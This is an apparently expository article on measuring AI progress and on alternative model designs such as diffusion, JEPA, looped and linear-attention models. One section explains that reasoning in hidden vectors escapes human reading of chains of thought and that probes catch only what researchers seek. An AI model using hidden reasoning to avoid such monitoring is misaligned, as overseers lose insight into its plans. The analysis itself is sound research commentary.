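A program can score most of METR's tasks, but METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The November update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

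Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. It later repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

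Models can improve quickly at tasks where success is clear, such as strategy games. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models struggled to beat the video game Slay the Spire in spring 2026, but six months later won more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since a program can reward a passing test or a won game within minutes or hours. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, and experts may disagree even then. But none of these results shows that judgement has stopped improving. A pass mark cannot show whether models are getting closer to it if they all fail. In a better test, people would rank the work of several generations of models without knowing which model produced it.

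Most benchmarks also don't measure whether a model learns from experience, since each attempt starts afresh. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times in a row. According to Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten games, and they improved almost as much as people do. This compares improvement rather than skill, so the models may still have played worse than people. A game also gives clear feedback, unlike most jobs, though earlier models hardly improved even with that feedback.

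### Why a trend over time is not a return on scale

A rise of 14 points a year says how fast the best models improved, not how much any particular investment contributed. Over the same years, developers used more computation, found better training methods, prepared better data and hired more researchers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the yearly gain is

gain = a · log₁₀(yearly growth in compute) + b

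where a is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute brings, and b is the number that better methods and data bring each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, very different values of a and b explain the same trend:

| a, points per tenfold compute | b, points per year from methods | Gain with fivefold growth | Gain if growth slows to 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
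| 10 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The three explanations fit the past equally well, and their predictions differ only when the growth rate of compute changes. Even then, the formula is too simple, because researchers need compute to discover better methods, so a shortage of chips could also lower b.

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which makes the causes even harder to separate. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

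Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public scores do show Anthropic speeding up. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. Some of the speedup was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the record when it came out. But Fable 5.2 added about 11 more points in the five months after Fable 5, when Anthropic had little left to catch up on.

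Measuring the return on scale requires varying computation while keeping everything else the same. The Llama 3.1 models come close to meeting this condition. All three were trained on roughly the same amount of text, so the 405-billion-parameter model used about 50 times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter model. It scores 13.6 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in computation. Most of that gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the uncertainty ranges of the two larger models overlap.

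The opposite comparison is between models of the same size trained with different methods. Llama 3.3 scores 127.4 with 70 billion parameters, while Llama 3 scored 122.6 at the same size less than eight months earlier. Better training after pretraining probably explains much of this gain, though the ranges overlap here too. These are all open models from 2024 without reasoning training, so neither figure necessarily applies to the leading models of 2026.

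For those models, a developer would have to publish the computation used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning separately, along with scores at several fixed limits on thinking. Results from a few smaller models trained the same way would help even more. Laboratories very likely have these results because they need them to plan large runs, but publishing them would also help their competitors.

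### Two Stanford reports and an earlier survey

Two reports from Stanford University seem to disagree about where AI capability is heading. The AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, stated in April 2026 that "AI capability is not plateauing". In November, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), whose expert panel reports every five years, described scaling as running short of data and affordable compute.

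The AI Index describes results so far, and later scores agree with it. AI100 addresses what developers will have available for further scaling. Both can be right, because capabilities can rise until an input runs out, and better methods can keep them rising afterwards. If the first row of the table above were correct, slower growth in compute would cut progress from 14 points a year to 8. Progress would slow seriously, but returns would not plateau, since each tenfold increase in compute would still bring 20 points. The shortage would hardly affect progress if the last row were correct.

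In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence. About three quarters thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The ECI record was around 143 at the time and has since risen by about 30 points, but no ECI score corresponds to general intelligence. Reasoning models were only a few months old, so many respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean larger pretraining runs. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say whether they have only scaled up the approaches of early 2025.

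## Models that predict in another order or another space

Three alternatives to the standard design change either the order in which a model writes or what its network predicts. Diffusion models can fill in text in many orders. Joint-embedding models predict a compressed description of what comes next, and energy-based transformers score a draft prediction and then improve it.

### Filling in the gaps

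A masked diffusion model starts with a text made up entirely of gaps. In each round it predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of its predictions and tries the rest again. Suppose the training texts contain "She sells old books" and "They sell old books" equally often, and nothing else:

| Round | Text so far | Predictions for the gaps | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | She/They (50% each), sells/sell (50% each), old, books | old, books |
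| 2 | □ □ old books | She/They (50% each), sells/sell (50% each) | She |
| 3 | She □ old books | sells | sells |

The model wrote four words in three forward passes. Keeping both words in round 2 would have saved another pass, but the network predicts the word in each gap separately, so half the time it would have produced "She sell" or "They sells". The more tokens a model keeps per round, the faster it writes and the more often its words don't fit together.

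Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the training. Developers pick a random rate t between 0 and 1 for each text and replace each token with a mask token, which marks a gap, with probability t. The network then has to restore the missing tokens:

loss = −average of (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | text with gaps)

The sum covers only the gaps, and dividing by t makes up for the smaller number of gaps when t is low. For example, if t is 0.5, the text is "She □ old □", and the network gives "sells" and "books" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, then the loss is (0.11 + 0.22) / 0.5, or about 0.66. The network is a transformer in which each position can also use later ones. Diffusion therefore changes the training objective and the order of generation, but can keep most of the architecture.

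The simplest diffusion models never change a token once they have filled a gap, so they can't correct their mistakes, although supporters often say that diffusion models can. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies. The model can turn some finished tokens back into gaps, or it can start from random words instead of gaps and change any of them in any round. With the first remedy, a score for how closely the output resembles human text rose from 0.40 to 0.66 as the number of rounds increased from 1,024 to 4,096. Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04 and an autoregressive model 0.76.

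### LLaDA and its successors

Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8% and Llama 3 scored 57.6%. LLaDA also beat GPT-4o at giving the previous line of a poem, a task left-to-right models do worse on because of the reversal curse.

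A later version, iLLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* that its base model averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, slightly ahead of the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B at 63.3%. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA averaged 67.1% on a similar set, behind Qwen's 77.1%. The researchers attribute much of that gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen received.

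*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. The closest comparison at equal size comes from Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). The team retrained Gemma 4 26B, an autoregressive model that uses 3.8 of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, to write 256 tokens at a time, starting from random tokens. The retraining used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma's own training. The finished model can still write from left to right, so the table shows results for the same weights in both modes. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

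| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (%) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, %) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 | 375 |

Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from Inception, which does not disclose the model's size. The speeds of Mercury and LLaDA were measured on different hardware, so only the first three columns can be compared fairly. Gemma's speed already reflects the use of a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead.

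DiffusionGemma is fast because it produces many tokens each time the chip loads parameters from memory. When a chip writes one token at a time for one user, it spends most of its time on that loading and little on arithmetic. A DiffusionGemma pass loads more of the model's parameters and computes at 256 positions, so it takes about three times as long as a left-to-right pass. But the model finishes a block in about 12 passes, averaging roughly 20 tokens per pass, which makes it about seven times as fast as plain left-to-right generation.

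The loss of accuracy has at least two causes. When DiffusionGemma writes from left to right, it recovers 15 of the 19 points it loses on AIME, so generating in parallel causes most of that loss. On LiveCodeBench it recovers only about 2 of 8 points, so retraining caused most of the loss there. DiffusionGemma also writes shorter chains of thought, with an average of 4,001 tokens compared with Gemma's 7,207.

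Google DeepMind's researchers also give an example in which looking ahead helps. They asked both models to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to state the answer before the reasoning, with no thinking beforehand. Gemma wrote −1, worked through the steps, and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma's first draft also began with −1, but over five rounds it changed the answer to −15 and then to −25 as the reasoning took shape later in the text. A reasoning model gets the same benefit by doing the calculation in its chain of thought.

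However, DiffusionGemma can't change a block once it has finished it, and it writes an average response as about 16 blocks, from left to right. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors therefore still applies, with blocks in place of tokens. As with tokens, the model can still correct an earlier error in a later block.

### Choosing which gap to fill

Training on random gaps is harder than training from left to right. A four-word sentence gives an autoregressive model four prediction problems, one per word. A diffusion model has 32, because each word can be missing along with any selection of the others. Some of these gap-filling problems are practically unsolvable. When generating a text like "8,633 = 89 × 97", a diffusion model can write the primes first. But during training it also sees texts in which only the primes are missing, and nobody knows how to recover them efficiently when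 the numbers are large enough.

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) proved in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* that, given standard conjectures, such problems are common even in some simple kinds of data. They also tested a diffusion model on ordinary text in different orders. Although its training had favoured neither order, the model's loss was lower from left to right (3.171) than in random order (3.245), so left to right seems to be a good order for ordinary text.

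Sudoku has no such order, because the easiest cell to fill differs from puzzle to puzzle. A model that must start in the top left corner often has to guess. Kim and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on Sudokus and changed only how it chose the next cell.

| Sudokus solved (%) | Ordinary | Harder than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 42 million parameters | 9.7 | |
| The same, taught a good order for each puzzle | 87.2 | 32.6 |
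| Diffusion, 6 million parameters, random order | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Diffusion, most probable digit first | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion, widest margin first | 89.5 | 49.9 |

The last two rules differ in how they measure certainty. The first fills the cell whose top digit has the highest probability, while the margin rule fills the cell with the largest gap between its two most likely digits. Suppose the model gives one cell a 49% chance of being a 5 and a 48% chance of being an 8. In another cell, it gives 45% to a 3 and no more than 10% to any other digit. The first rule fills the first cell, even though 5 and 8 are almost equally likely there, and the margin rule fills the second. With the margin rule, the diffusion model beat an autoregressive model seven times its size, even though the larger model had been trained on examples solved in a good order.

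*Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trains a small extra network to choose which cell to fill next. With a diffusion model of about a billion parameters, the learned order did much better than both the fixed rules and an order based on how people solve Sudokus.

Choosing the order therefore removes a limit in puzzles like these, but it isn't enough to make a general model good at them. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudokus until Google DeepMind trained it on them, and then it solved 84%.

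### More from the same text, at a higher price

Diffusion models also gain more than autoregressive ones from training on the same text repeatedly, which would matter if good training text ran short. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model and a matched autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code repeated about 150 times. The diffusion model ended up ahead. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found the same with 100 million tokens. Repeated training reduced the loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for autoregressive ones, but the diffusion models needed much more computation to benefit.

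One likely reason is that a diffusion model has different gaps to fill each time it trains on the same text. If so, randomly altering the input could help other models too. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) hid random tokens in the input but kept an autoregressive loss, and got almost the same result as with full diffusion. Ni and colleagues also added noise to an autoregressive model's input, and found that this helped but did not match diffusion. The two results conflict, perhaps because the methods differed, but both suggest that a model can get much of the advantage while still predicting the next token.

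In any case, 150 passes over the data are infeasible at the largest scale. Training a model with 2.9 trillion parameters for even 100 passes over the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public text would take about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, some 500 times as many as a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

Diffusion models are at a disadvantage when fresh training text is plentiful. A widely cited study found that they need 16 times as much training computation to predict text as well as an autoregressive model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and got a factor of 17.8 using the old measure, which averages over random orders. When they scored the same models in the order the models use to generate text, the factor fell to 12.8. A more efficient design that writes in blocks of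 32 tokens reduced it to 7.8, and using blocks of four tokens reduced it to 3.0.

That is a large improvement, but part of it comes from making diffusion models more like autoregressive ones. A model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive. Shorter blocks reduce how far the model can look ahead and how many tokens it can generate in parallel.

### Why diffusion has not taken over

Developers can avoid most of the extra training by converting an existing autoregressive model, as Google did with DiffusionGemma. But this still requires training an autoregressive model first, and DiffusionGemma is less accurate than the model it was converted from.

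Diffusion's speed advantage also depends on how many people use the chip at once, because an autoregressive model can serve many users with each load of its parameters, which keeps the chip from sitting idle. In Google DeepMind's measurements, autoregressive Gemma overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at around 32 simultaneous requests, although the team had not yet optimised its software for that many requests. Diffusion is therefore better suited to answering a single user quickly than to serving many users in a busy data centre.

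Kuleshov and colleagues expect faster generation to help most with reinforcement learning and long reasoning, since both use many tokens. Their argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, because developers usually generate many training responses at once, and DiffusionGemma loses its speed advantage under those conditions.

Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to diffusion models, because the usual methods need the probability of each response the model wrote. An autoregressive model computes this by multiplying its token probabilities, but a diffusion model could have reached the same text in too many ways to add up, so developers have to approximate the probability.

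Nobody has yet tried diffusion at the scale of the leading models. Training iLLaDA took about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of 6 · N · D. That is close to Chinchilla's budget in 2022 and about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

### LeCun's case for predicting representations

LeCun's own programme departs further from language models. In a 2022 paper he argued that a system needs a world model, which predicts the results of actions, to reason, plan and act in the real world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on the field, illustrates the idea with a glass knocked off a table. A small child who has watched things fall knows that the glass will break, while a language model has been trained only on descriptions.

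When a glass shatters, nobody can predict where each splinter will land. A model trained on video to predict every pixel therefore uses much of its capacity on details that are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. LeCun wants models to predict a representation instead, a list of numbers that can record that the glass is broken and leave out where each splinter landed.

His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns what the system sees now, x, into a representation. A second encoder does the same for what comes later, y. A predictor then tries to get from the first to the second, given an action a:

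error = distance(predictor(encoder(x), a), encoder(y))

The system can easily reach zero error without learning anything if the encoders turn every input into the same numbers. Designers prevent this in several ways, for example by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, takes a new picture and replans. The search is built in and happens before the system acts, whereas a language model that plans in writing has to learn how to search.

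The objection to predicting pixels is weaker for text. A language model can handle uncertainty well by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, while no model can list every possible next frame of a video. Still, predicting tokens well doesn't guarantee that a model represents the world accurately. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which a model trained on directions for New York taxi routes gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. The transformers that memorised star graphs, however, did form something like a map.

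### V-JEPA 2, LLM-JEPA and AMI Labs

The best-known test of LeCun's approach is V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the representations of those parts. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account.

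V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories it had no training data from. It picked up objects and put them elsewhere in 65–80% of attempts, and took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video. But for these tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate steps. The results show that planning over predicted representations works for short movements, but not whether the system can break a long task into steps by itself.

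LLM-JEPA, by Hai Huang, LeCun and Randall Balestriero (2025), applies the idea to text. It uses pairs that express the same thing in two ways, such as an English description and the matching line of code. The model trains on next tokens as usual, but also learns to predict the representation of the code from that of the description. On one such task, accuracy rose from about 57% to 71% for a Llama model with a billion parameters. The largest models tested had about 8 billion parameters. The finished model still writes one token at a time, so the method supplements next-token training and doesn't test whether anything could replace it. It also needs suitable pairs, which most text lacks.

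LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to work on world models at a new company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The article also says that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the JEPA training target in theory but found current models brittle. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun again called large language models a dead end in July. In September, AMI's Michael Rabbat said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

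Success is also hard to define. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 cites, complains that people now use "world model" to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would lead to general intelligence.

### Improving a prediction by descent

An ordinary transformer spends one forward pass on each token, however hard the choice is. Energy-based transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, can spend more. The network receives the context and a candidate prediction, and returns a single number, the energy, which is low if the two fit together. The model starts with a random candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy:

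new candidate = old candidate − step size · slope of the energy

Suppose the candidate is a single number y and the energy is (y − 3)². Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.25, the candidate moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.63, and approaches 3, where the energy is lowest. For text, the candidate is a full set of probabilities for the next token, so the model still writes from left to right. It also avoids scoring whole texts, which would require an impossible sum over all texts.

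Gladstone and colleagues report that their models' loss fell up to 35% faster than an ordinary transformer's as they added data, parameters or computation. The design also lets a network spend extra computation on a single token, which improved predictions on text by 29% more than it did for the ordinary model. But each step of descent requires a backward pass as well as a forward one, so both training and use take more computation.

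The largest of these models had only 800 million parameters, and a model that improves faster with computation can still be worse at a given scale. In an invented example, the energy-based model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the floor, starts 20% higher than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model's excess loss falls as computation to the power −0.05, and the energy-based model's exponent is 35% larger in size, the energy-based model catches up only once computation for both has grown by a factor of about 33,000. Small differences in the measured rates would change that figure enormously, so only much larger training runs can settle whether the advantage is real.

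## Networks that loop, compress memory or keep learning

Looped transformers apply more computation to one token in a simpler way than energy scoring does. The network passes the text through the same layers several times before it predicts, which makes it deeper without adding parameters.

### Using the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors, four middle layers repeat, and two final layers produce the probabilities. With r loops, the text goes through

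depth = 2 + 4r + 2

layers, or 132 with 32 loops. Each loop receives the previous loop's output and the original input. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of about 32, so that the finished model could work with few loops or many.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 loop | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 42 |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 29 | 65 |
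| SciQ (science questions) | 47 | 94 |

These gaps exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a network trained to loop about 32 times will do badly when stopped after one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that never looped. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 2% on GSM8K and the looped model scored 10%, but the looped model had used far more computation per token. They estimate that training the looped model took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary transformer, was trained with a similar amount of computation on five times as much text, and it scored 66% on GSM8K. It also had better data, so we can't tell from this comparison which design is better.

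The model can stop looping once its prediction hardly changes from one loop to the next. With this rule, it used about 3.5 more loops on moral-scenario questions than on high-school mathematics. But training was easy to get wrong. In one failed run the network produced the same vector for every token, and in another it learned to make predictions without using the loops.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a pair of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each loop, a small extra network called a gate gives a probability of stopping. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the chance of having stopped is 20% after one loop, 60% after two and 88% after three. A user who sets the stopping threshold at 50% gets the prediction from the second loop. The results below use four loops, and the last row shows versions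 trained further on worked solutions.

| Accuracy (%) | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 66.7 |

Ouro matches models about three times its size on many tests, even though Qwen3 was trained on almost five times as much text. Some of Ouro's large lead on MATH500 may come from the worked answers in its last stage of pretraining, and it falls behind on AIME. The smaller Ouro uses its 1.4 billion parameters four times per token, so it does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion. Looping therefore saves memory for parameters more than it saves computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that each loop delays the answer by another full pass, and that standard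 software stores attention's keys and values separately for every loop.

Zhu and colleagues found that looping made a network much better at combining the facts it had stored, but did not help it store more. With or without loops, the network stored about two bits per parameter, so a looped model would still need many parameters to store a large number of facts, such as people's birthdays.

Four loops also leave the depth fixed, at 96 layers for the smaller Ouro and 192 for the larger, so the limits on a single forward pass still apply. A model can avoid these limits only if it loops more as problems get longer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped model can in principle imitate a chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, however, and cut them to four when the loss became unstable. Reinforcement learning did not significantly improve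 Ouro either, partly because the usual software for generating training responses is built for models in which every token takes the same path through the network.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, which replaces the words in a chain of thought with vectors. Like latent lookahead, it feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input. In the star graph with three arms, a written step has to name 9, 8 or 5, but a vector can represent all three to some degree, and later steps can drop the arms that don't lead to the goal. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that need a lot of search. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that each vector takes up a place in the context, unlike a pass through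 a loop.

A vector can also carry far more information than a token. Geiping's model chooses from 65,536 tokens, so each one conveys at most 16 bits, while its internal vector has 5,280 numbers. Much of the vector's capacity may be unusable noise, but a model that reasons in vectors can keep some information that would not fit in a token.

This makes human oversight harder. People can read a chain of thought, even if it does not always give the real reasons for an answer, but they can't understand 5,280 numbers by reading them. A safety team that looks for dangerous plans in written reasoning would have to rely instead on probes and similar tools, which find only what researchers think to look for.

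Zhu and colleagues argue that looping can make reasoning more faithful. Ouro can produce a prediction from its state after any loop, and they report that these intermediate predictions agree with the final output more closely than written reasoning does. But an intermediate prediction does not show how the model reached it, and close agreement might only mean that the answer was already fixed after the first loop. For now, looping hides only part of the reasoning, because the reasoning versions of Ouro still write out their steps.

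### Tiny networks and the ARC puzzles

The most surprising results from looping came from networks too small to write a sentence, tested mainly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which a grey column separates two panels and the answer marks the cells filled in both. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average paid online worker solves 77% of the public test puzzles in the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that when a harder second version appeared in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second.

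*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with only 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples. One part updates slowly and acts as a planner, while another updates quickly and acts as a worker, a design inspired by the brain. HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested what HRM's parts contributed in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. But an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points in the same training setup. Much more of the score came from an outer loop that feeds each draft answer back in for refinement. A single refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Training with refinement raised the score by more than 15 points even when the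 finished model answered in one pass.

HRM also learns each puzzle's rule during training, not when it answers. It receives the test grid and an identification number for the puzzle, and must already have learned from the puzzle's example pairs what that number stands for. When ARC Prize trained it on only the 400 test puzzles' example pairs, without the other 560 puzzles, it still reached 31%. This was not cheating, because the hidden solutions never appeared in training. But HRM needs retraining for every new puzzle, which makes it a poor basis for a general assistant.

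In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed the two-speed design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a scratch vector, updates the scratch vector six times, then uses it to revise the draft. Three such cycles make a round, and the model runs up to 16 rounds. TRM solved 87% of very hard Sudokus, while HRM solved 55%. Most of the gain came from backpropagating errors through a whole cycle of updates during training. When Jolicoeur-Martineau backpropagated through only the last step, as in HRM, TRM solved 56.5%.

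The large models have since overtaken these networks on the ARC Prize leaderboard. The scores come from partly different sets of puzzles, but the gaps are too large for that to matter.

| Score (%) | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32 | 2 | |
| TRM | 7 million | 45 | 8 | |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 94.5 | 60.4 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | undisclosed | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
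| GPT-6.2 | undisclosed | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. When the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting and a lower cost. That reasoning may be ordinary text that OpenAI does not show, so the result is evidence that better memory around a model helps, but it is not evidence for or against reasoning in vectors.

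TRM shows that repeated refinement can substitute for parameters on a narrow task that has exact answers, but not that a small network could replace a language model, which also has to store knowledge.

### A memory that stays the same size

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. State-space layers such as Mamba, and a related group called linear attention, keep a memory of fixed size and update it at each token. Linear attention stores a matrix S. To record that a value v belongs to a key k, it adds their product:

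S ← S + v · kᵀ

Multiplying the matrix by a key then returns the value stored under it. The trouble is that the layer only ever adds. Suppose a key of length 1 stands for "the price", the text first gives it as 3 and later as 5. The memory then returns 8. Gated DeltaNet, the linear layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, uses the delta rule, which first looks up what the memory already holds and writes only the difference:

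S ← S + β · (v − S·k) · kᵀ

With a writing strength β of 1, the layer retrieves 3, adds 2 and returns 5 afterwards. *What Broke & Why* describes this as correcting instead of blindly accumulating. The "gate" in the name lets old entries fade.

In these layers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each attention head's memory is one matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An ordinary head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so its memory is as large as the matrix after 64 tokens and about 15,600 times as large after a million. But the matrix can hold at most 128 keys without interference between them. Beyond that, each added name or number blurs others, so such layers are weak at recalling exact details from long documents.

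In the common designs, a fixed memory that changes at every token does not get around the limit on serial computation. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that Mamba and similar layers, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. Mamba's updates only rescale its memory and add to it, so a computer can combine many of them at once. This makes training fast, but it also means the layer performs no long chain of dependent steps. The delta rule can do more if β may go up to 2, because a write can then swap two stored items, as tracking shuffled objects requires. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* cites theory that Gated DeltaNet can learn features that attention and Mamba layers cannot.

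### Why developers mix the two

Most developers who use these layers keep some attention for exact recall and use the more efficient layers for the rest, as *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. Raschka lists 23 open-weight models that pair DeltaNet-style layers with attention. The ratios in the table come from *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

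| Model | Fixed-memory layers | Per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma 2B | Gated linear recurrence | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| Olala v1.0 Mini | 29 Mamba-3 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron-H 56B | 54 Mamba-2 | 5.4 |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | Mamba-2 | 9 |

According to *What Broke & Why*, three teams independently settled on about three linear layers for every attention layer. Equal numbers waste memory on attention's stored keys and values, while a ratio of seven to one reduces recall. Removing the linear layers from Qwen3.5 multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. But the model has three times as many linear layers and was trained with both kinds, so the test shows how much it depends on each kind and is only weak evidence about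 which is better.

The share of full attention is still shrinking. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers and makes the other 24 sparse, so each position in those 24 attends to only some of the earlier ones.

The developers of Mellum 2, a model that completes code in an editor, tried the Qwen recipe and rejected it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every mixed version was noticeably slower on short inputs for a single user. The developers attribute this to immature software and expect the gap to shrink.

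### Learning while in use

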